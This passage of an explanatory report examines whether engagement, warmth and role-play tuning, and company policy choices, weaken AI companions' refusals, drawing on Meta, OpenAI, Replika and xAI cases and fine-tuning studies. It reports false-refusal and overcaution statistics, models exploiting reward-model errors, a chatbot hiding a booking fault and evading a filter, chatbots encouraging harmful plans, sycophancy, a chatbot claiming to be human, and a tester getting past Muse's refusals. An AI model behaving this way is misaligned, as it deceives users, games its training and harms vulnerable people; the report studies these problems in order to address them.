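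The episode is strong evidence that users' ratings can make a widely used assistant worse within a single update, but it is much weaker evidence about refusals. The model had passed OpenAI's safety tests, which mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the company didn't report that the model had started answering requests it should decline. Mostly, the model failed to push back against users. The ratings also came from all kinds of ChatGPT users, so we can't tell how many came from people who treated it as a companion. OpenAI did say it had learned that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier.

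OpenAI promised to let problems such as sycophancy block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change could protect refusals if people come to appreciate them later. It would help much less if the company measured long-term satisfaction by whether people come back, since HH had also done well on that measure.

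## What happens to refusals when models are tuned for engagement, warmth or role-play

A reward model that gives refusals low scores may or may not produce a chatbot that refuses less, and finding out requires comparing the chatbot before and after tuning. Meta has published a long record of tuning a companion product for engagement, but the record covers only mistaken refusals. Academic researchers have run smaller experiments that measure how tuned models handle harmful requests.

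### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

*CharacterFlywheel* describes the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions between early 2024 and spring 2025, starting from its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. It tested the first seven mostly in-house and released the other eight after the public launch in July 2024.

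For each round of training, annotators chatted with the characters or read logged conversations. They picked the more engaging of two replies and rewrote poor ones. Meta changed many of the questions it asked annotators over time, but always asked whether a reply was a false refusal and whether it repeated a stock phrase. Meta was therefore deliberately trying to reduce false refusals, whereas the bias against refusals in its experiment with hearts was an unintended result of users' reactions.

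Meta compared each public version with the existing one in a seven-day A/B test, usually giving each about 10% of traffic. It measured breadth, roughly the share of days people used the characters, and depth, meaning how much they used them if they used them at all.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | False refusals, user prompts | False refusals, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
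| 8 (Aug 2024) | −0.4% | +3.5% | not given | 21.5% |
| 9 (Sep) | +1.7% | +1.4% | 48.8% | 19.8% |
| 10 (Sep) | +2.1% | +3.8% | 30.7% | 16.8% |
| 11 (Oct) | +4.5% | +18.2% | 28.5% | 17.7% |
| 12 (Nov) | +0.1% | −2.9% | 26.5% | 15.5% |
| 13 (Jan 2025) | +2.1% | +19.4% | 19.3% | 19.1% |
| 14 (Feb) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 14.9% | 13.0% |
| 15 (Mar) | +0.4% | +5.0% | 20.4% | 14.6% |

Engagement clearly rose over the period, though some of the smaller changes are within the margin of error. False refusals clearly fell, but it is hard to say by how much. In the main text, Meta reports a drop from over 20% of replies to user prompts to under 5%. The table uses figures from Meta's appendix, which fall from 48.8% to 20.4% and never go below 14.9%. Meta doesn't explain the difference. The appendix is probably the better guide because it gives a number for each version. The test prompts were probably harder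 than ordinary chat, since a popular product can hardly have wrongly refused half of all messages. Meta also doesn't say whether it used the same prompts for every version, and a change in the prompts could account for part of the fall.

Kireyev calls refusals a "churn driver", or a reason customers leave, for companies that build on other firms' models. Meta's figures only loosely support this. Version 12 had fewer false refusals than version 11 on both sets of prompts, yet engagement stalled. Version 15 had more false refusals than version 14, but its users still chatted more. Many other things also changed between versions. For example, in version 9 Meta let users ask the characters for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7%.

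The characters also became less preachy. Meta reports that the share of replies with a moralising tone fell from 26.9% to 18.6%, but this covers only versions 3 to 6, all from before the launch. A related measure suggests that the trend continued, with the share of replies without a preachy tone rising from 76% in version 4 to 95% in version 11. Most users would welcome this, but a character that has learned not to lecture may also have learned to push back less. Meta reports no measure of whether characters still objected to bad plans.

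Version 12 was the clearest failure. Its replies scored higher than the previous version's on Meta's reward model in 70.7% of comparisons on user prompts, but in only 43.7% on internal prompts. Real users chatted slightly less. Meta concluded that the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and decided that later versions should win less than 65% of such comparisons. Meta reports that all later versions stayed within this limit, but the appendix gives 68.1% for version 14, which produced the largest gain in breadth.

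This safeguard would do little to protect refusals. Meta noticed the problem with version 12 because the two reward scores diverged and engagement fell. If a version answered more requests it should have declined, and users liked the answers, both scores and engagement might rise together.

### No figures for warranted refusals

*CharacterFlywheel* does not report rates of warranted refusals or harmful replies. The only violations it counts are cases where a character broke its creator's instructions, and their rate fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Meta counts refusals to discuss appropriate topics as violations, so this rate is partly another measure of false refusals.

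Meta included safety examples in two stages of the characters' training and released only versions that had passed automated checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. Passing these tests makes a collapse in refusals unlikely, but refusals could still decline gradually if each version passed by a smaller margin than the last.

Meta also ran external filters throughout. They screened characters when users created them and automatically blocked unsafe messages and replies during chats, so users' experience is little evidence of what the model itself would have refused.

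Meta removed unsafe material from user conversations before using them for training, which may even have encouraged the model to refuse less. In the conversations that remained, a refusal would nearly always have been a mistake, so the model could have learned to avoid refusing in general. The separate safety examples should have counteracted this, but Meta doesn't report how well they worked.

In the earlier hypothetical, versions B and C both halved their refusals, but only C gave up many that were warranted. Meta's record doesn't show which version its characters resemble, so the change could be correction or erosion.

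### Learning to play a character

To test how role-play training affects refusals, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned a separate copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to play each of 95 characters, including Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*. They then gave each model the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of plainly harmful requests, and had GPT-4o judge whether the model refused.

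The original model refused 98.5% of the 520 requests, and the role-play models refused 74.8% on average. Models playing more villainous characters refused less often. But cheerful characters could cause trouble too. The model playing Po, for example, used his playful tone to justify harmful acts.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with ten characters and three models, using AdvBench and two other collections of harmful requests. They also tried SaRFT, a method they designed to preserve refusals during role-play training. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that the models refused.

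| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary role-play tuning | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

After role-play training, all three models became worse at refusing, but Llama lost 22 points and Gemma only 7. Only Llama became worse at refusing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Its refusal rate for these fell from 79% to 46%, while Qwen's and Gemma's rose by about 2 and 6 points.

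Almost any developer would want its model to decline these requests, so most of the lost refusals were warranted. But not every lost refusal is a harmful answer, since a character that responds to a question about bombs with a silly joke has neither refused nor helped anyone. The models were also small, and a company with more resources would probably mix in safety training, as Meta did.

It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from role-play itself, because the comparison didn't include models fine-tuned on equally harmless text without characters. That kind of training can weaken refusals too. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained models on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers, which raised the rate of harmful answers in eleven categories of forbidden content, according to Cheung and Yang (2026) in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe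 LLM Fine-Tuning*. Some of the damage from role-play training may therefore be a side effect of almost any further training. But that can't easily explain why villains lost more refusals than other characters, so the role itself probably matters as well.

If so, demand for lively characters alone could lead a companion company to weaken refusals unintentionally, even if no user had complained about them.

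### Warmth without a loss of refusals

Training a model to sound warmer can leave its refusals intact. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They used 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, in which GPT-4o had rewritten the chatbot's 3,667 replies to sound warmer without changing their content. The warm models refused harmful requests from AdvBench about as often as the originals.

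The warm models did become less reliable in other ways. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, training for warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, because the warm models more often agreed with it. To check whether fine-tuning alone was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better.

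So a companion can become more sycophantic and still refuse harmful requests as often as before. A developer that checked only refusals would have missed the increased sycophancy in the warm models.

The choice of training data probably helped. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted the conversations into six types, one of which was refusals, and drew equally from each, partly to avoid accidentally teaching the models to stop refusing. They found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I can't", according to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). This search would also have caught some ordinary apologies. Still, the models were trained on many examples of a chatbot declining kindly, and a company that trains on its most popular companion chats may have few of these.

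There are two more reasons to be cautious about the result. First, AdvBench requests are blunt, and current models refuse nearly all of them. Second, the researchers added sadness and expressions of closeness to factual questions but not to harmful requests, so they didn't test the case that matters most for AI companions, where an unhappy user asks a companion they trust for something it should refuse.

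The other reason comes from their own test on conspiracy theories, which counted a refusal to spread disinformation as a correct response. The warm models' failure rate on this test was 5.4 points higher. The combined score doesn't show whether they refused less or corrected fewer falsehoods, but the result suggests that warmth could weaken refusals in cases less clear-cut than those in AdvBench.

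### Empathetic data that does weaken refusals

Cheung and Yang tested warmth training again on four small models and found more damage. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned each model on 1,431 examples from one of several collections of emotional conversation, then gave it 300 harmful instructions and recorded how often it complied.

| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
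|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 37% | 94% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75% | 88% | 59% | 90% |
| ESConv | 55% | 44% | 41% | 85% |
| Lahnala-style selection | 78% | 84% | 79% | 89% |
| PersonaFuse, difficult users | 36% | 43% | 34% | 51% |

The Llama model had little safety training and complied with almost everything from the start, so it had few refusals to lose. For the other three, the effect depended heavily on the data. EmpatheticDialogues, a widely used collection of conversations about feelings, nearly doubled Qwen's failures. ESConv, a collection of emotional-support conversations, did less damage and even improved Mistral. None of the collections had safety labels, so a developer would have no obvious way to tell which to avoid.

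Cheung and Yang's second experiment followed the Oxford study more closely, using the same source of conversations and the same method of rewriting replies. This time, warmth training raised compliance with harmful instructions in two of the four models. On a second set of adversarial prompts, it made one of the four worse.

This doesn't refute the earlier null result, because the training was much more forceful. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step can move a model's weights, was 20 times as high as the one Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models. The training also ran for up five passes through the data instead of two, and the models were mostly smaller. Plausibly, warmth training can damage refusals when it is forceful but leaves them intact when it is gentle. Confirming this would require training the same model at several learning rates and testing its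 refusals each time.

The last row of the table suggests a remedy. The user in these conversations is sceptical, blunt and hard to please, which psychologists call low agreeableness. Cheung and Yang argue that in most friendly conversations the warm reply is also the compliant one, so a model learns warmth and compliance together. A difficult user separates warmth from compliance, because the chatbot has to stay kind without giving way.

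They tested this by rewriting both sides of the conversations in their second experiment. Making only the users more difficult restored much of the models' safety, but the models gained little or no warmth. When GPT-4o also rewrote the chatbot's replies to be warm and calming, all four models became warmer than the originals and complied with fewer harmful requests. The rewritten data contained no harmful requests or explicit refusals. The method also did better than ordinary warmth training on conversations about mental health.

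The idea is promising, but some of the evidence is weak. Cheung and Yang chose low agreeableness after trying ten personality types on Llama with the same benchmark they later used to evaluate the method, so the other three models are a fairer test. The improvement for Qwen in the second experiment could be due to chance. Cheung and Yang also looked for the supposed link between warmth and compliance in the models' internal activity. Ordinary warmth training reduced that link in all four models, including the ones that became less safe, so the link is a poor explanation for the loss of safety.

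One of the paper's examples is also less reassuring than the paper suggests. When a user asks for the best way to torture someone, the model trained on ordinary warm replies offers methods along with emotional support. The improved model apologises, says it isn't sure what the user means, and offers to help if the user explains further. It gives no harmful information, but it never declines. A persistent user would explain, and the main tests stopped after one message. In a small trial with longer conversations, the new method failed in one of 50 cases and ordinary warmth training failed in three.

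### When users reward harmful replies

Training a model for role-play or warmth can weaken its refusals by accident, but when a model is trained on user feedback, users may directly reward the behaviour that the developer wants to prevent.

In 2024, Williams and Carroll trained chatbots, mainly Llama 3 8B, on feedback from simulated users. In their therapy scenario, the user describes an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or attacking someone, and gives a thumbs-up if the chatbot encourages it. The original model behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users' harmful plans and sometimes giving advice on how to carry them out.

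The study measured harmful replies, not refusals, but a model that used to discourage violence and now gives advice on it has presumably lost some warranted refusals too. The same pattern appeared in larger models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The simulated users were programmed to reward encouragement, so the experiment shows how training changes a model if people behave this way, but not how many people do.

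Adding ordinary safety training helped little. Williams and Carroll mixed in examples from two public safety collections, making up as much as 75% of the training data, but the model still learned to encourage harm in the therapy scenario. Its scores on standard tests improved, so the developer would have had more confidence in a model that was barely safer.

They also had another AI model remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This worked better, but not reliably. In a ticket-booking scenario, the chatbot had first learned to hide a technical fault by claiming a booking had succeeded. With the filter in place, it learned to talk users out of making the booking instead, which was harder to detect.

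Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the damage even without extra safety training. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

In a newer study, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly update a model on feedback from simulated users who give only kind or practical feedback and accept refusals without complaint. If refusals weaken under these conditions, the cause can't be that users punish them. The design would therefore be a useful control for any company that wants to know whether its users' dislike of refusals is weakening them or whether repeated retraining is enough.

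### Keeping refusals during tuning

SaRFT, the method that Zhao and colleagues developed for role-play, looks for training examples that could damage refusals even though they seem harmless. It starts by giving the original model two sets of instructions. One describes the character, and the other describes the character and also tells the model to be unsafe. For each reply in the training data, it then calculates two scores:

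role score = log(P_role / P_original)

unsafe score = log(P_unsafe / P_original)

Each P is the probability that the model would write that reply under the given instructions, or with no instructions for P_original. SaRFT treats the reply as risky if its unsafe score is higher than its role-play score. Suppose the original model would write a reply one time in a million, the role-play version four times in a million and the unsafe version six times in a million. The scores are log 4 = 1.39 for role-play and log 6 = 1.79 for unsafe, so the reply counts as risky. P_original is the same in both scores, so a reply counts as risky whenever the unsafe version is more likely to write it than the role-play version.

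The model still learns from the risky replies, but it pays a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour on them:

loss = role-play loss + λ × drift on risky replies

The number λ sets the penalty's weight. The scores depend on the character, so a villain's training data contains more risky replies than a hero's and therefore gets more protection.

Across the three models, SaRFT prevented between 56% and 82% of the loss of refusals that ordinary role-play training caused. The characters were about as convincing as those produced by ordinary training. Llama's role-play score was 26.9 with SaRFT, 26.6 with ordinary training and 21.5 before tuning. So a company could make a model's characters livelier and keep most of the model's refusals, although Llama tuned with SaRFT still refused 8 points less often than the original model.

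The four existing defences that Zhao and colleagues compared with SaRFT were less dependable. On Gemma, all four left the model refusing less often than ordinary role-play training did. The refusal rate was 72% with one of them, Vaccine, compared with 91% after ordinary training. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another.

None of these tests measures how the protective methods affect false refusals, since the prompts were all harmful. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score. SaRFT's strong role-play results make it unlikely that it refuses everything, but a companion company would want to check for false refusals, because its users would notice them.

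Companies can also test a reward before using it on real people. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes how the developers of a mental-health chatbot tried several rewards on simulated users. Some rewards led the simulated users to ruminate more and disclose less, so the developers didn't release the models trained on them. They deployed one version, after people had reviewed its simulated conversations. The study didn't test refusals, but a companion company could do so by placing harmful requests late in long, affectionate simulated chats. The simulated users would have to react to refusals much as real users do, which is hard to guarantee.

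SaRFT and better training data are probably most useful when refusals weaken by accident, because the developer gains nothing from the lost refusals and can restore many of them without giving up much. If users reward the harmful answers themselves, each new round of feedback tends to undo the repair. The developer would then have to change what the training rewards and accept that some users will like the result less.

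## Company decisions to loosen or keep refusals

Managers can also weaken refusals deliberately, by deciding that the company's rules are too strict. These decisions are often easier to trace than the effects of training, because employees argue about them in emails and executives announce them in public. The reason is harder to establish, because companion users may have demanded the change, the old rule may have blocked too many harmless requests from adults, or both.

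### Replika's reversal

Until early 2023, paying users of Replika could have erotic conversations with their companions, and the app's advertising promoted this. In January 2023, Vice reported that some users were complaining of unwanted sexual advances from their Replikas. The next month, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind the app, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children. At about the same time, Replikas began to refuse erotic role-play, even with users who had treated them as partners for years.

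The timing suggests that the regulator influenced Luka's decision, but doesn't prove it. The regulator's case was mostly about privacy. It ended in May 2025 with a fine of five million euros for failings that included unclear privacy notices and a lack of age checks (Browning, 2026, *Stealing Hearts, and Data*). A company could fix all of these and still allow erotic role-play for adults.

Many users reacted to the change with grief and anger. Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that people who had joined before February 1 could go back to the earlier version. She wrote that the company could make up for their loss only by giving them "their partners back exactly the way they were". People who had joined later didn't get this option.

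This is unusually direct evidence that companion users can make a company withdraw a refusal. Kuyda said the users' distress was her reason, and the reversal took less than two months.

*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that the update made users feel that their companion had become someone else. The more users felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. Experiments supported the same explanation. In further experiments, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend.

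So the users were probably protesting the loss of a particular partner as well as the refusals. Users attached to a permissive companion will experience any new limit as a loss, which makes limits easier to loosen than to tighten. A company that sets firm limits from the start might therefore meet less resistance than one that adds them later.

The case is weaker evidence about refusals that protect people from harm. Luka had allowed erotic role-play before February, and a fictional scene between an adult and a chatbot doesn't endanger a third party the way help with spyware does. We can't tell from this case whether Luka would have given way as quickly over more dangerous requests.

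### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI planned a similar relaxation for ChatGPT but hasn't gone through with it. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow age-verified adults to have erotic conversations from December. He said OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive out of concern for people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many other users. According to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, he thought the company could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases".

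OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's erotic "Adult Mode" to early 2026, then shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes objections from all three groups. Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and one senior employee left over it. Advisers warned that erotic chats could lead to unhealthy attachments, and one feared that ChatGPT would become a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that OpenAI's well-being advisory board had unanimously opposed the plan. Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

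All three articles rely on the same Financial Times report, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI did confirm to the Financial Times that it had put the feature on hold. It said it wanted long-term research on the effects of erotic chats and emotional attachment before deciding, and wanted to focus on its main products, such as coding assistants.

The investors' objection is the most informative about demand. If many people would pay for a ChatGPT that accepts erotic requests, the upside should not look small. Perhaps the investors underestimated the market or thought smaller companies already served it. Either way, they apparently judged that this demand wasn't worth the risk, despite their strong financial interest in OpenAI's growth. That counts against the idea that commercial pressure always favours fewer refusals.

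OpenAI also had trouble building the feature. Its engineers had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content, and found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. Models trained on data that included sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

This difficulty makes refusals more durable, because a manager who wants to remove one can't simply order the model to stop refusing. But a company that tries anyway may lose refusals it wanted to keep. Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of side effect in role-play experiments with much smaller models. The Financial Times report gives no rates, though, so it is unclear how often OpenAI's models produced such scenarios, or whether more work would have solved the problem.

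The age check was another obstacle. OpenAI's software estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT, and according to The Decoder it mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With 100 million underage users a week, that would put up to 12 million of them on the wrong side of the check:

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

Even if only a small fraction of them had looked for erotic conversations, that would be a lot of children. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its error rate was within the normal range for the industry. Even if that is true, the industry's normal range may be too high for this purpose.

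OpenAI has not formally cancelled the feature, and some coverage still describes it as possible. On September 6, 2026, a column in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, reported that OpenAI had set no launch date and that the existing limits on erotic content still applied.

### The Raine lawsuit

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, has accused OpenAI in a lawsuit of relaxing its rules on suicide. Raine took his own life in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, The Next Web reports.

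In October 2025, the family amended their complaint to add a claim about OpenAI's written rules. They allege that in 2022 the company's guidelines required the model to refuse to discuss suicide and self-harm. They say that in May 2024, shortly before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI introduced new rules that required the model to stay in the conversation, give the user space to feel heard and encourage them to seek help. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide off its list of prohibited content and instructed the model to take care in risky situations instead. The family argues that the company made these changes to keep people talking.

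OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it said that he had misused ChatGPT in ways its terms forbid, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been thinking about suicide long before he began using it. In March 2026, The Next Web counted the lawsuit among at least eight that blame ChatGPT for users' deaths. The case was still pending then, and the family's account of OpenAI's motive remained an allegation.

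Part of the claim is easier to check because OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. The May 2024 version told the model not to change the subject or end the conversation when a user brought up mental health problems. But the rule doesn't show why OpenAI wrote it, and it is also consistent with Ni and Yang's argument that abrupt refusals can harm people in distress.

Staying in a conversation is different from giving dangerous information. A chatbot can listen to a suicidal user, urge them to call a helpline and still decline to discuss methods. If ChatGPT did discuss methods with Raine, the new rule about staying in the conversation didn't require it to. The family could plausibly reply that a model instructed never to leave is less likely to keep refusing after hundreds of messages. Testing this would require running the same long conversations with models trained under the old and new rules.

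If the family is right about the motive, OpenAI valued engagement over a warranted refusal. That would support only part of the claim about companions, because it wouldn't show that people who wanted an AI companion had asked for the change.

### Meta's rules for romantic chat

The evidence of motive is much better for Meta, because New Mexico obtained internal messages for a lawsuit over child safety. A January 2026 Reuters report carried by DZRH News, *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, describes the messages.

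When Meta was releasing its companion characters in early 2024, some of its safety staff objected to romantic and sexual uses. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that Meta could not defend letting adults create romantic partners who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. According to a summary of a meeting on February 20, Mark Zuckerberg thought that Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and should explain its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship". He wanted adults to be able to have "racier" conversations about sex.

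According to another message from that month, however, Zuckerberg wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers and stop adults from creating underage romantic partners. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, cites this in the company's defence and accuses the state of picking documents selectively.

In March, however, two employees discussed work on romantic chatbots that would be open to users under 18. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the managers responsible for generative AI had refused and called it Zuckerberg's decision. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?"

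Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages. Daring Fireball's *Meta's Response to Reuters Report on 'Romance AI Chatbots' for Teenagers* (2026) fairly points out that the filing contains employees' claims that he had rejected parental controls, not proof that he did. But the employees were writing to colleagues at the time, with no lawsuit over the chatbots in prospect, so their messages are better evidence than accounts given years later.

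The messages are more about freedom of choice than about engagement. The evidence for an engagement motive comes from an earlier Reuters investigation, carried by RNZ (2025). Two people told Reuters that in 2024 Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for being too cautious with companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Current and former employees said Meta's rules reflected its emphasis on engagement. Meta didn't comment on what Zuckerberg had told staff.

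Concern about boring chatbots and lost engagement is close to the motive that the claim about companions requires. But the sources are anonymous, and the complaint may have been partly justified, since Meta's characters were wrongly refusing many harmless requests in 2024. A product manager could reasonably want to fix that without wanting to weaken refusals that protect people.

In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors. According to a summary by People of Color in Tech (2025), the Journal's sources said Zuckerberg had approved an exception to the ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. Meta called the Journal's tests "so manufactured" that they were hypothetical, and estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of responses over 30 days. *Meta's AI chatbots were happy to make things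 sexual* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Meta changed the chatbots anyway.

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, described it as "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* reports that Meta's legal, policy and technology teams and its chief ethicist had approved the rulebook. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the passages were mistaken and contradicted Meta's policies, and the company removed them.

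Those passages allowed a chatbot to flirt with a child. Stone's answer implies that Meta also had a stricter policy. If so, the people who trained and tested the chatbots had two contradictory standards, and several departments had signed the more permissive one.

Meta tightened its rules for teenagers after the report but changed less for adults. It blocked conversations with teenagers about romance and self-harm, and in January 2026 it removed their access to AI characters until it had built a new version. It kept the rules that allowed romantic role-play with adults. Stone admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports*. The company declined to release the revised rulebook, so outsiders couldn't check what else had changed.

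New Mexico won $942 million in its case against Meta, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). That includes $375 million in penalties and $567 million to repair harm to young people's mental health. The outcome also includes five years of supervised reforms. The department's summary of the claims and verdicts covers Meta's social networks and doesn't mention chatbots, so the judgment is not a finding that Zuckerberg weakened the companions' limits.

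### Muse and the persona who never says no

Meta has since brought sexual role-play to Muse, a more general product. Announced on September 8, 2026, Muse is a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user over long periods. Users can name it, give it an avatar and change how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse AI Is Winning Over Older Adults. Privacy Experts Are Worried* that some older Americans use it for company as well as everyday tasks.

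Muse can have sexual conversations with adults, which has angered some sex workers because Meta restricts much milder material from human creators. *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) describes how one of these sex workers, an adult performer called Vanniall, tested Muse by asking it to play her. She posed as a fan who wanted to practise meeting Vanniall at a convention. She based the scene on a real evening when a fan tried to pull her towards the bathrooms and stopped only when she threatened to call security.

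She told Muse that the character "shouldn't say no to anything". Muse declined to set up a real person as "someone who never says no to anything". She then suggested that it research her work and let the character consent on that basis. Muse declined again, replying that her professional work isn't consent to a private encounter. These are good refusals because each gives a specific reason, and the second also answers an argument that might have persuaded a less careful model.

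But the refusal protected little more than Vanniall's name, because Muse still created a "fictional" woman who was identical to her in every important way. With light prompting, it then played out an explicit scene in which the character agreed to everything the fan wanted and escalated each advance.

This is a single test by someone looking for a weakness, so it can't show how often Muse complies after first refusing. Still, a count of refusals would include two from Muse, even though the user got the partner he had asked for. Even with Li and colleagues' method, which assesses what the user actually gets, a tester would find this only by continuing the conversation after the refusals.

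Muse is also the clearest example so far of the last step in the chain, the spread of looser limits from companions to general assistants. Meta first relaxed its limits on romance for characters inside its social apps, and two years later its general agent was having sexual conversations too. However, this example concerns content that Meta chooses to allow for adults, and no internal document connects the rules for Muse to demand from users of the earlier characters.

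### xAI's companions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a flirtatious companion part of what it sold. In July 2025, it added animated characters to its Grok app, at first for paying subscribers. The best known was Ani, a young woman in the style of Japanese animation. xAI's instructions told the model to play a jealous girlfriend who was madly in love with the user. Users earned affection points by talking to her, and at higher levels she wore less and talked more explicitly.

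Ani therefore had limits, but as with Harmony, a user who kept playing could unlock what was at first withheld. Such limits give people a reason to come back but do not protect anyone. The age limit was also weak, since Apple's App Store rated the Grok app as suitable for ages 12 and over when Ani appeared.

Ani's design suggests a commercial motive, though it isn't documentary evidence of one. xAI built Ani with few refusals, so nobody had to pressure it to remove them. This may be the more common way for demand to affect refusals. A new product can attract people whose requests existing companions refuse, without any company relaxing its rules.

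xAI's problems seem to have made OpenAI more cautious, whereas the claim about companions predicts that competition would have pushed OpenAI to follow xAI. Engadget reports that Grok's generation of fake nude images of real people, including children, added to investors' doubts about ChatGPT's adult mode. Those images came from Grok's image tools, not its companions, but investors evidently thought the reputational risk was similar.

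### Whether the old rules were too cautious

Companies can defend these decisions by saying that the old rules treated adults like children. This is partly right, because erotic fiction is legal, many adults want it, and a chatbot that refuses to write any will turn down many harmless requests. Altman gave this reason publicly, and Zuckerberg's reported remarks about choice are consistent with it.

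The defence that a company is only correcting its overcaution works best for OpenAI. Such a company would loosen the rules for adults, keep them for everyone else and hold back if it couldn't tell the two groups apart. OpenAI did roughly this, though only because staff, advisers and investors objected, and Altman had announced the feature before the age check was good enough. In August 2026, the company also introduced a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with tighter limits on self-harm, violence and sexual content. This version isn't allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user.

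Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that by switching off harmful features for teenagers, OpenAI has in effect admitted that it chooses to leave them on for adults. That doesn't quite follow, because a limit that is sensible for a 14-year-old can be patronising for a 40-year-old. But he is right that OpenAI now has to defend the difference as a choice, since it can no longer say that a stricter ChatGPT is impractical.

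The defence is much weaker for Meta, because excessive caution towards adults does not justify letting chatbots be romantic with children or denying parents a way to turn them off. Meta calls the passages about children an error, but several departments approved them, which suggests that the company paid more attention to what the chatbots were allowed to do than to who would use them.

Some adults are also less able to look after themselves than others. Browning describes the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef whose thinking had suffered after a stroke. Meta's chatbot "Big sis Billie" repeatedly told him she was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to meet her and died three days later. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford worries that lawmakers will focus on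 age limits and leave lonely or vulnerable adults with little protection. An age check would not have helped Wongbandue, but a rule against chatbots claiming to be human might have, with very little loss to other adults.

The two explanations are also hard to separate, because companies learn largely from users' complaints that they have been too cautious. Replika's users, for example, were demanding a companion that didn't refuse them, but they were also adults asking for something legal. Determining which explanation fits better would require figures for both false and warranted refusals from before and after each change.

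It also matters what the rules cover. Replika, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all loosened, or considered loosening, their limits on sex and romance, which are the limits companion users complain about most. The Raine family's claim, which is disputed, is the only one in this section about rules against serious physical harm. No manager argues in the internal messages or public statements that a companion should help its user spy on a former girlfriend because customers would like it more.

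## How often companions and general assistants hold a boundary today

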